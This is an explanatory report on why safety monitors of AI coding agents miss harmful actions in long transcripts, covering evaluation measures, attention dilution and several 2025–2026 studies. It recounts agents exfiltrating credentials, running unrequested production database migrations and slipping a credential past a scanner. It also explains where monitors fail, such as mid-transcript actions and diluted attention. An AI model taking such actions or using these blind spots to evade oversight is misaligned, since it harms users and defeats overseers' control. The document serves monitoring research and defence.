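# Monitoring long agent transcripts with safety classifiers

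## Transcripts, monitors and the measures used to judge them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step the model reads the session so far, including the output of earlier tool calls, and writes either text or a new call to a tool, such as a shell command or a file edit. The transcript is the full log of the session. A monitor is a second system that reads the transcript and returns a verdict or a suspicion score, so that someone can stop a harmful action or at least learn that it happened. Developers use monitors because safety training does not prevent every harmful action and agents write far more than people can check.

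Most tests of monitors used short transcripts, but working agents now produce long ones. People who rely on monitors therefore need to know how well the test results apply to long transcripts.

### What a transcript contains and how long it is

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents log the user's messages, the model's reasoning in encrypted form, the text shown to the user, each tool call with its arguments, and each tool result. A monitor that works from these files can therefore read only the actions and the visible text.

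Much of what an agent reads has little to do with its current step. Every call to the model carries the standing instructions, the definitions of all available tools and the complete message history. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, examined 857 sessions and classed 21.8% of the tokens sent to the model as waste, mostly definitions of tools that the agent never used and old tool results that it no longer needed. (A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word.)

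In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, half of all Claude Code steps began with more than 126,000 tokens already in context. One step in ten had more than 467,000, and one in a hundred had more than 918,000. Codex, which has a smaller context limit, levelled off near 231,000. These figures count steps, most of which come from long sessions. The median session had only 25 tool calls.

A transcript can also contain more text than the agent's model ever read at once. When the context nears its limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. About one in ten sessions in the same logs went through it at least once. A monitor that sees only the agent's current context may therefore see a paraphrase of the user's original instruction, whereas the full log still has the original. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer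 run, from an evaluation of AI research skills, that generated almost 13 million tokens and went through eight compactions. Sub-agents, further copies of a model that do parts of the work for the main agent, accounted for 89% of the tokens.

Monitors have to classify coding agent transcripts that now often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely contained transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, and the transcripts used to develop monitors can be shorter still. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tuned their monitors on two sets of synthetic transcripts with median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens.

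### A running example

In a hypothetical coding session of 500,000 tokens, a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow page in a web application. The developer's first instruction forbids the agent to touch the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent then takes hundreds of harmless steps, reading and editing files, running tests and receiving long error messages.

Suppose that near token 250,000 the agent runs a command that sends a credentials file to an outside address. This is a local violation because a reader who saw only the command and the few lines around it would recognise the harm.

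Now suppose that near token 450,000 the agent changes a table in the production database, using the kind of command developers run all day. The command is harmful only in light of a sentence almost 450,000 tokens earlier, which makes it a linked violation. To catch it, a monitor has to connect the two passages.

Both parts of the example resemble real incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents that include a model uploading an engineer's authentication token to an internal computing cluster and attempting migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. In each case the model had taken more initiative than the user intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model got a credential past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable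 on their own. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If that holds for other agents, long sessions will produce more linked violations and also make them harder to find, though this is an inference and these sources include no measurement of it.

The distinction between the two kinds is less clear than the example suggests, because permission can appear anywhere in a transcript. Perhaps the developer asked the agent an hour earlier to send that file to that address, which would make the alarming command legitimate. A monitor that judges only the surrounding lines will therefore both flag legitimate actions and miss dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had identified the dangerous action but misclassified it as authorised by something the user had said.

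### Kinds of monitor

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model instructed to look for harm. Storf and colleagues define their monitor as a model and a prompt. It reads the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs, writes some reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Changing what such a monitor looks for takes only a new prompt.

A guard model, such as Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that guard models are often tied to their own list of harm categories. The guards they tested had no category for prompt injection, in which an agent obeys a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output.

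An activation probe scores a transcript using the agent model's activations, the long vector of numbers the model computes for each token, rather than the text. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a set of learned weights and adds a constant, which gives one score per token. A further rule then combines these scores into one for the whole transcript. Probes need access to the model's internals, so in practice only whoever runs the model can use them.

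Monitors of the same kind can differ in what Pramod and colleagues call view (which parts of the transcript a monitor sees) and cadence (at which points it gives a score). Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has a narrow view. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or any tool outputs. Anthropic found that adding these back made detection worse on its test set of overeager actions, and suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the monitor. However, the narrow view can hide where the agent got its information. In the running example, this monitor would see both the first instruction and the database command. But if the agent had learned from a configuration file which address belonged to production, the monitor would not see the line that connects the two.

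Whether a monitor can prevent anything depends on when it runs. Anthropic's monitor runs during the session and judges actions before they execute. The monitor that OpenAI built after its incidents also runs during the session, follows the whole trajectory as it unfolds, and can pause the agent and alert the user. Other monitors read the transcript once the work is over. One of these is OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests.

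For some harms, a late flag is of little use. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful transcript, running from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 is correct but too late to prevent the harm. The median window was 10 messages where a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and only 2 for prompt injection. For the split requests, all the monitors they tested were poor at placing their first flag inside the window, even those that separated harmful from harmless transcripts well.

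### Counting errors

Suppose that testers give a monitor 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts, and that it scores each one from 1 (unsuspicious) to 4 (very suspicious). The threshold is the lowest score at which the monitor raises a flag. These counts are invented for illustration:

| Score | Harmful transcripts with this score | Harmless transcripts with this score | Recall with the threshold here | Miss rate | False positive rate |
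|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 900 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the threshold at 3, the monitor flags 50 + 20 = 70 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Recall, the share of harmful transcripts it flags, is 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. It also flags 5 + 15 = 20 of the 1,000 harmless transcripts, a false positive rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches another 20 harmful transcripts but adds 80 false positives.

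Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. The company's monitor blocked 937 of those commands, a recall of 89%, while the testers stopped 143, or 13.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and these figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't measure how often the monitor blocks harmless ones.

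Anthropic's earlier account of the same system reports both false positives and misses. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real overeager actions. When a slower check reviewed the calls that the first had flagged, the false positive rate dropped to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

Those percentages are per tool call, so they differ from rates per transcript. If errors were independent and every call had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the median session in Zhu and colleagues' logs, with 25 tool calls, would have about a 10% chance of at least one. The longest 1% of sessions, with 1,438 calls or more, would average about six each. Anthropic's design tolerates this because a blocked agent can usually try another approach. False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that sends every flagged transcript to a human reviewer, especially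 because real harm is rare.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes a monitor without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts, which make 100,000 pairs. Each pair adds one point if the harmful transcript scores higher and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 50 harmful transcripts with score 4 scores higher than 995 harmless ones and ties with 5, which gives 997.5 points. Adding up all four rows gives 92,925 points, so the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On prompt injection, Pramod and colleagues' monitors that judged the agent's actions reached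 0.99, and those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52.

An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Storf and colleagues therefore count only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 20%, and Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10%.

Distinguishing AUROC from recall also matters for long transcripts because recall at a fixed threshold can fall in two ways. Extra length might lower all scores equally, or it might bring the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts closer together. If every score in the table fell by one point, the order of the scores would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.93. With the threshold still at 3, however, recall would fall from 70% to 50%, and the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5%. A new threshold would correct for this uniform shift, but it would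 not restore a monitor's ability to separate harmful from harmless transcripts if their scores had moved closer together.

### Attention and the KV cache

Prompted monitors and guard models are, with few exceptions, transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer relates distant parts of a text to each other through attention. For each token it computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process the current token, the network compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and turns the results into weights:

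aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here q·kⱼ is the dot product, which is large when the query and key match well, and d is the length of the vectors. The sum runs over all tokens that the current token can attend to. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and the weights add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads that do this in parallel, and each head has its own queries, keys and values.

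In the running example, a monitor at the database command near token 450,000 can use the first instruction only if some attention head gives weight to its tokens, or if an intermediate token already carries their content. Every harmless token in between adds a term to the softmax denominator.

A transformer runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole input, and the hardware can process the tokens in parallel. Each token still has to be compared with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, from about 5 billion per attention head for 100,000 tokens to about 125 billion for 500,000. In the second phase, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass over everything before it. A monitor that answers with a single word therefore uses nearly all its computation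 on prefill, while one that reasons first also needs an extra pass for every token of its reasoning.

During decoding, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory instead of recomputing them. This KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Providers can also keep the cache between calls and reuse it if the new input starts with exactly the same text. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 95.7% of input tokens came from such a cache. Anthropic uses the same property in its two-stage monitor, where both stages read identical input up to the final instruction, so the second can reuse almost all of the first stage's computation. Mason points out that the saving is limited because the model must still attend to the cached tokens for every token it writes.

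Keys and values depend on the weights of the model that computed them, so a monitor that runs on a different model from the agent cannot reuse the agent's cache and has to process the 500,000 tokens itself. An activation probe avoids this computation because it uses vectors that the agent's model has already produced.

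## What happens to frontier-model monitors as transcripts grow

Language models tend to do worse on many tasks as their input grows. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found an uneven and often surprising decline even on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words. These were general tasks, so the results cannot show how often a monitor would miss a harmful action.

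*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested three frontier models as monitors and found that all three missed more harmful actions in longer transcripts. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Martin and Roger did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the developer of Opus 4.6.

### How the test worked

Martin and Roger kept the harmful action fixed and varied how much harmless text surrounded it. They took this text from real Claude Code sessions that one of them had run.

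For the easier of their two test sets, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell calls in a harmless transcript. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. These are local violations, like the credentials upload in the running example.

The harder set uses sessions from the monitoring benchmark MonitorBench in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change firewall settings, so a monitor has to judge the command in the context of the rest of the session. Martin and Roger left each session intact and added harmless transcripts either before it or both before and after it.

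This way of padding leaves the agent's task as close to the harmful action as before. In the running example, by contrast, almost 450,000 tokens separate the developer's instruction from the database command. The experiment therefore measures how well a monitor finds a harmful passage in a long transcript, but gives little evidence of how well it connects two distant passages. Martin and Roger note that they tested only attacks that occupy a short stretch of the transcript, and that attacks spread over all of it could be even harder to detect.

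Martin and Roger gave the monitors a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. The monitors had to judge whether the dialogue contained potentially harmful actions. The prompt listed categories such as sabotage, deception and the weakening of security, and described legitimate activities not to flag. The answer had to begin with "true" or "false", so a monitor could reason only beforehand, in the model's separate thinking mode. Martin and Roger ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort.

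They also adjusted each model's prompt slightly until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They did not measure this false positive rate precisely, so one monitor may have been stricter than another. They therefore trust comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths more than comparisons between models.

### More misses in longer transcripts

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the firewall sessions, the monitors missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as they did in the original sessions. The models could accept inputs of this length. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists a limit of one million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can evidently miss something in a transcript within its input limit that it would have caught in a short one.

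The ratio does not give the miss rates themselves. A monitor whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have missed at most about 3% of the original sessions, since no miss rate can exceed 100%. If one monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 30% and another's from 40% to 80%, the first has a much larger increase by ratio but still catches 70% of what it should, compared with 20% for the second. A ratio of 30 does show that a monitor can look almost perfect on short transcripts and be unreliable on long ones.

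All three monitors were also much worse at detecting the obvious one-line commands in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every command in the long transcripts.

Detection also depended heavily on position, and was worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. When the firewall sessions had harmless text on both sides, about 600,000 tokens in total, a monitor that answered without reasoning caught only 5% of them. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also fell in this test, but much less. Martin and Roger conclude that a misaligned agent that could not normally get past a monitor might do so in a long session.

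More reasoning usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when it had one, and a larger budget did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall sessions with padding in front. Reasoning plausibly helps because it lets a monitor go back over the transcript before answering, whereas a monitor without reasoning must answer "true" or "false" as soon as it has finished reading.

These results do not show how much of the loss a different threshold could recover. From "true" or "false" verdicts alone, we cannot tell whether the monitors became more reluctant to flag anything or worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Testers would also need to measure the false positive rate precisely at each length to find out. The monitors may even have become more suspicious, in which case some of their correct flags on long transcripts were lucky, and their ability to tell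 the two kinds of transcript apart declined more than the recall figures suggest. This is a real possibility, because *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that false suspicion increased with length in a different test.

### Attempts to restore detection

Martin and Roger noticed that the models could recognise the one-line commands as harmful if the transcript stopped immediately afterwards, but not when judging the whole transcript at once. So after each tool call in the monitor's copy of the transcript, they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions.

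The reminders helped with the obvious commands but not with the firewall sessions that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A likely reason is that a reminder draws the monitor's attention to each command, which is enough when the command looks harmful by itself. In the firewall sessions, the monitor also has to decide whether the command was appropriate, and the reminder adds no information about that.

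Reminders could also raise recall just by making a monitor more suspicious in general. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading recall can be without matching harmless cases. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a language model to judge the runs from only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. These faults did not change the reply, so the model saw the same text as in the corresponding correct runs and flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. Instructions to check individual steps can therefore improve detection without adding many false alarms, at least in a simple simulated setting. Testing whether reminders do the same in a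 transcript of several hundred thousand tokens requires measuring the false positive rate with the reminders in place.

Martin and Roger also tried running the monitor at several points in the session. In the most thorough version, the monitor rereads everything so far and gives a verdict after every action. To save computation, they considered checking after only a sample of the actions. More frequent checks improved detection because the monitor could judge the harmful action while it was still recent.

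In the running example, the agent uploads the credentials file near token 250,000 of 500,000. This puts the upload in the middle of the finished transcript, where detection is worst. If the monitor ran shortly after the upload, the upload would be near the end of a transcript about half as long.

However, a check of this kind removes only the text that comes after the action, and in the tests with padding in front, earlier text alone was enough to cause many more misses. Repeated checks should therefore recover only part of the lost recall. False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they do over tool calls, though probably more slowly because successive checks share most of their text. Frequent checks also take a lot of computation, since each one covers the whole session so far.

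Finally, Martin and Roger fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on monitoring tasks with contexts of 65,000 tokens. They compared two kinds of training data:

| Training data | Effect on one-line commands | Effect on firewall sessions with padding in front |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
| Generated logs with a policy to apply to them, such as a record of company spending and rules on who needs approval for what | Small improvement | Worse than before |

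The large improvement came on a test that closely resembled the training data. Martin and Roger suspect that the model had mainly become more sensitive to shell commands that look out of place, and they do not consider either dataset good enough to train a monitor for real use. Making the generated logs more varied did not improve the results.

The generated logs require the model to apply a rule to entries elsewhere in the text, much as detecting a linked violation does. Training on them made the model worse on the firewall sessions, which suggests that skill at applying rules to artificial logs does not carry over easily to real transcripts. But the training contexts were less than a tenth as long as the 800,000 tokens of padding used in the main test, so the experiment does not show how training on longer examples would affect performance.

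Martin and Roger nevertheless see some promise in the result. If a modest amount of fine-tuning can produce a large gain even on one narrow task, the model was probably not using its full ability before. Developers might then be able to reduce the problem with better training, though no one has yet shown this for subtle actions.

### Declines within 20 steps

Detection can also appear to get worse with length among very short sessions. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write sessions of 3 to 20 steps, based on 127 patterns of real incidents. In each harmful session, a label marks the step where the agent first departs from its task. The detectors see one step at a time, and only their first flag counts.

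The main measure in this benchmark is the early intervention rate, which is the share of detected harmful sessions that the detector flagged at the departure or within the next three steps. A flag before the departure earns no credit because the agent had not yet done anything wrong. The rate measures timing, so a detector can score well on it while missing many harmful sessions.

Felicia and colleagues compared a language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini), a pattern matcher with 847 fixed text patterns, a list of 23 categories of behavioural constraint, and a hybrid that passes uncertain steps from the pattern matcher to the judge. All four had lower early intervention rates in longer sessions:

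| Detector | 3–8 steps | 9–14 steps | 15–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| Hybrid | 52% | 41% | 31% |
| Pattern matcher | 34% | 26% | 18% |
| Constraint list | 24% | 18% | 12% |

The pattern matcher compares each step with the same fixed patterns, so earlier steps do not affect how it handles later ones, yet its rate fell by almost half. At least part of the decline in the table must therefore come from the measure itself rather than from difficulty in reading longer text.

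One reason is that a flag earns credit only within a four-step period, which is half of an eight-step session but a fifth of a 20-step session, so a flag at a random moment is more likely to earn credit in the shorter session. Another reason is that longer sessions usually contain more harmless steps before the departure, and a false alarm at any of them uses up the first flag. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the agent departs from its task at step 4, the detector has an 86% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm. If the agent departs at step 12, the chance is 57%.

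The language-model judge flagged 36.4% of the harmless sessions in the data behind these figures, compared with 5.6% in a smaller set that Felicia and colleagues had kept separate from development. Its early intervention rate was also lower when the departure came late in the session (49%) than when it came early (68%), as one would expect if false alarms often came before the departure.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the effect of context, because it varies only how much of the session the judge can see:

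| What the judge sees | Early intervention rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 52% | 58% |
| Three earlier steps as well | 56% | 60% |
| Five earlier steps as well | 59% | 62% |
| All earlier steps | 55% | 60% |

The judge did best with five earlier steps, and Felicia and colleagues suggest that irrelevant early steps dilute the useful information. The result agrees in direction with Martin and Roger's, but the differences are small. With 639 harmful sessions and a recall of about 60%, each early intervention rate is based on fewer than 400 sessions and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the 4-point gap between five earlier steps and all of them could easily be due to chance. In the running example, a limit of five steps would also hide the developer's first instruction, so the monitor could not recognise the database command as a violation.

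### A general decline, or a difference between models

All three of Martin and Roger's monitors performed worse as transcripts grew, which suggests that long transcripts are difficult for language models in general. But another experiment suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked language models to decide whether an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another. The assistant states a value, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must approve or block the session. Xu constructed the cases so that the value is equally likely to belong to either customer and nothing else in the transcript shows whose it is, so a monitor that reads a single transcript can do no better than guess. In another version, the monitor also receives a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and is told to block the session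 if the assistant's value differs between the runs.

Xu then varied the session length from 2 to 64 turns, with the value always stated halfway through. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions it approves. Monitors given a single transcript stayed at about 50% at every length. This result doesn't show how length affects monitors, because even the shortest transcript lacked the necessary evidence.

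In the more informative version, with two runs and a rule, average accuracy across seven models declined smoothly as the sessions grew, but no individual model followed this pattern. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short sessions did not predict which models would fail on long ones.

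Monitors also did better when they were given the rule. Those that had both runs but no rule averaged 55.9% in 16-turn sessions, compared with 65.8% for a single exchange. With the rule, they averaged 86.3% in 16-turn sessions and 90.0% for a single exchange. This fits the finding that reminders help with obvious commands, since in both cases the monitor did better when it was told exactly what to look for.

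Xu concludes that robustness to length is specific to each model, so developers have to measure it for each one. That conclusion is compatible with Martin and Roger's results because the two experiments cover very different lengths. A 64-turn session is short compared with the longest 1% of sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs, which have 1,438 or more tool calls. A model that shows no decline at 64 turns could still decline at 800,000 tokens.

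A formula from *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) shows how both results could be true. It describes a language model that reads a complete log and must approve or deny a request, where the right answer depends on particular events in the log. The model either connects the request with those events or loses the connection, in which case its answer no longer depends on the truth. The probability that it keeps the connection is

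σ = π + (1 − π) exp(−Σⱼ εⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of lines of type j in the log, and εⱼ measures how strongly lines of that type disrupt the connection. π is the share of cases in which the connection never breaks, however long the log is. If all lines are of one type and π is zero, the formula reduces to σ = e^(−T/τ), where T is the number of lines and τ is a decay length that varies by model.

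Two hypothetical models with decay lengths of 2,000 and 20,000 lines would keep the connection in 95% and 99.5% of cases in a 100-line log, so a small test might not show the difference. In a 5,000-line log, the first would keep it in 8% of cases and the second in 78%.

The task behind this formula resembles a linked violation more closely than Martin and Roger's test sets do, because the model has to connect a request with earlier events. However, the models were not looking for misconduct, so applying the pattern to monitors is an inference. The formula also depends on assumptions about how the connection breaks, and other curves might fit the same data.

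The different values of εⱼ imply that the content of the log matters as well as its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a study of retrieval in small models, likewise found that performance depended more on competing content than on length. If monitors behave the same way, the result of a padding test will depend on what the padding contains. Martin and Roger's padding came from one person's coding sessions, and a transcript full of security work might produce more or fewer misses.

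Other evidence also points to a decline that is widespread but varies greatly in size. In *LongGuard* (2026), six guard models got steadily worse on every benchmark as their input grew. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tests general long-context tasks, reports that Opus 4.6 scored best on 9 of 12 task variants but still lost much of its accuracy as the tasks became harder, while open-source models scored close to zero on most variants. These tasks do not involve monitoring, so the ranking may not carry over to monitors.

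These results suggest that any current monitor is likely to perform worse once transcripts are long enough, but they do not support a single figure for how large the decline is or where it begins. A developer cannot use a monitor's score on short transcripts, or the average score of other models, to infer whether that monitor works at 500,000 tokens.

### Monitors in use and newer models

The decline affects at least one model that a developer has used for real monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report on February to July 2026, Anthropic reviews internal agent activity with two monitors, one built on Opus 4.6 and the other on Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.6 monitor reads only what the agent's model wrote, not the preceding prompt. It probably reads much less text than the monitors in Martin and Roger's experiment, so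 their figures may overstate how much length affects it. The Opus 4.8 monitor also reads the prompt, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long session, but Martin and Roger did not test Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since come to rely more on this kind of review, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Outsiders have little information about how well such systems work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a human reviewer. Overall recall could therefore be lower than the published rate, even before any loss from transcript length.

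The models in Martin and Roger's experiment are also several releases older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are covered in a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page. No one seems to have published a test of how transcript length affects a monitor built on any model released after May 2026, although developers may have run such tests privately. Newer models may be better trained for long inputs, in which case the ratios of 2 to 30 would not apply to them.

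## Why evidence is missed when attention is spread over more text

Softmax makes the attention weights in each head of a transformer add up to one, so every harmless token added to a transcript takes some weight away from a harmful passage. This dilution is the best-supported explanation for why monitors miss more in long transcripts. An alternative explanation is that a long input impairs a model even when it has found the evidence. Experiments support both explanations, but nearly all of them used models far smaller than the monitors that Martin and Roger tested.

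### How the share of attention falls

Take one attention head and a text of L tokens, m of which belong to the needle. Suppose that every padding token has the same score s before the softmax, and that every needle token has the higher score s + D. The needle's total weight is then proportional to m·e^(s+D) and the padding's to (L − m)·e^s. The factor e^s cancels, which leaves the needle's share:

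share = m·e^D / (m·e^D + L − m)

With D = 3, each needle token gets about 20 times as much weight as a padding token, so a 50-token needle has the same total weight as about 1,004 padding tokens. The needle receives 51% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, where there are 950 padding tokens, but 0.2% in a text of 500,000 tokens, where there are 499,950.

| Length of text (tokens) | Needle's share with D = 3 | D needed to keep the share at 51% |
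|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 7.7 |
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 9.3 |

The last column follows from the ratio of the needle's weight to the padding's, m·e^D / (L − m). Between the first row and the last, the padding grows by a factor of 526, so e^D has to grow by the same factor to keep the ratio constant. This means D must rise by ln 526, or about 6.3, and the head must give a needle token about 10,600 times the weight of a padding token instead of 20 times.

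*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this result. If at least n padding tokens score within Δ of a one-token needle, the needle's attention weight is at most 1 / (1 + n·e^(−Δ)). If a constant fraction of the tokens score that close, the needle's weight goes to zero as the text grows. To guarantee the needle a fixed share of attention whatever the padding contains, the gap between its score and the padding's scores has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

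The theorem concerns the softmax, and other functions behave differently. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses one that gives a weight of exactly zero to any token whose score is far enough below the best. If k tokens share the top score and all others fall below the cutoff, each of the k receives 1/k of the attention at any length. (Faster methods that only approximate the softmax do not remove dilution in this way, and they add an error of their own.)

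Dilution should hurt more when a verdict depends on several passages. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) starts from an attention head with no preference (D = 0), for which the needle's share of attention equals its share of the tokens. If an answer requires k separate passages, the chance of success falls roughly as the k-th power of that share, so halving the share would cut the chance to a quarter when two passages are needed. This approximation is crude, but it agrees with the measured results. Added text hurt performance more on questions that combine several passages than on questions about one. By inference, a linked violation should also be more vulnerable to dilution than a local one, because it depends on two passages.

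### Padding that resembles the evidence

Real padding varies in score. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured the gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while it answered questions from a passage hidden among others. They measured it in the 1–2% of attention heads that gave the relevant passage the highest scores. The gap was about 7 to 10 against a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 against encyclopedia passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. On average, one token of these passages therefore took about 340 times as much weight as one token of filler.

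A small amount of similar text can take most of the attention. With gaps of 8.5 for filler and 2.5 for similar text, the middle of these ranges, the 50-token needle would receive 33% of the attention in 500,000 tokens of pure filler. If similar text replaced a tenth of the filler, the needle's share would fall to 1.2%. Accuracy followed the same pattern at 128,000 tokens. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total accuracy loss came from the first tenth of similar text.

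Agent transcripts contain few repeated filler sentences and many similar commands, so the smaller gap may be closer to the gap in monitoring. This inference comes from question answering, where the model has to find one particular fact. A monitor has to detect that something is wrong, and similar text may affect that task differently.

Dilution also appears at lengths closer to those of agent transcripts. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information in those heads did not reach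 the answer. But the model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, so the unfamiliar length may have contributed to the failure.

### LongGuard's test of guard models

The most direct evidence on monitors comes from *LongGuard* (August 2026). Chen, Wu and Hu took short prompts and responses, labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public safety benchmarks and surrounded them with Wikipedia text that a set of guard models had judged harmless. They then ran 15 guard models on the resulting texts, which were about 250 to 32,000 words long. Two of the models are counted twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

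Unsafe recall fell by 50 points on average between the shortest and longest texts. Safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a guard leaves unflagged, barely changed, with an average rise of 1.3 points. The averages hide large differences:

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 250 words | Unsafe recall, 32,000 words | Change in safe recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 69% | −1 |
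| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 50% | +11 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 33% | +11 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 7% | +6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 0.1% | −27 |

Safe recall fell in only four guards. At the longest length, the test software could not read 6.5% to 39.7% of these guards' answers, which counted as errors. In the other 11, safe recall rose by 3 to 17 points, which means these guards called more texts safe, whether or not the texts contained anything harmful. A lower threshold for flagging texts might therefore recover part of the loss, but the study examined output scores only for unsafe texts, so it does not show how much.

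Adding harmless text in such a test makes the text longer and the needle a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of texts filled entirely with copies of the unsafe needle, so its share stayed at 100% as the length grew. Recall fell by 18 points (from 85% to 68%) with repeated needles, compared with 51 points (from 76% to 25%) with harmless text.

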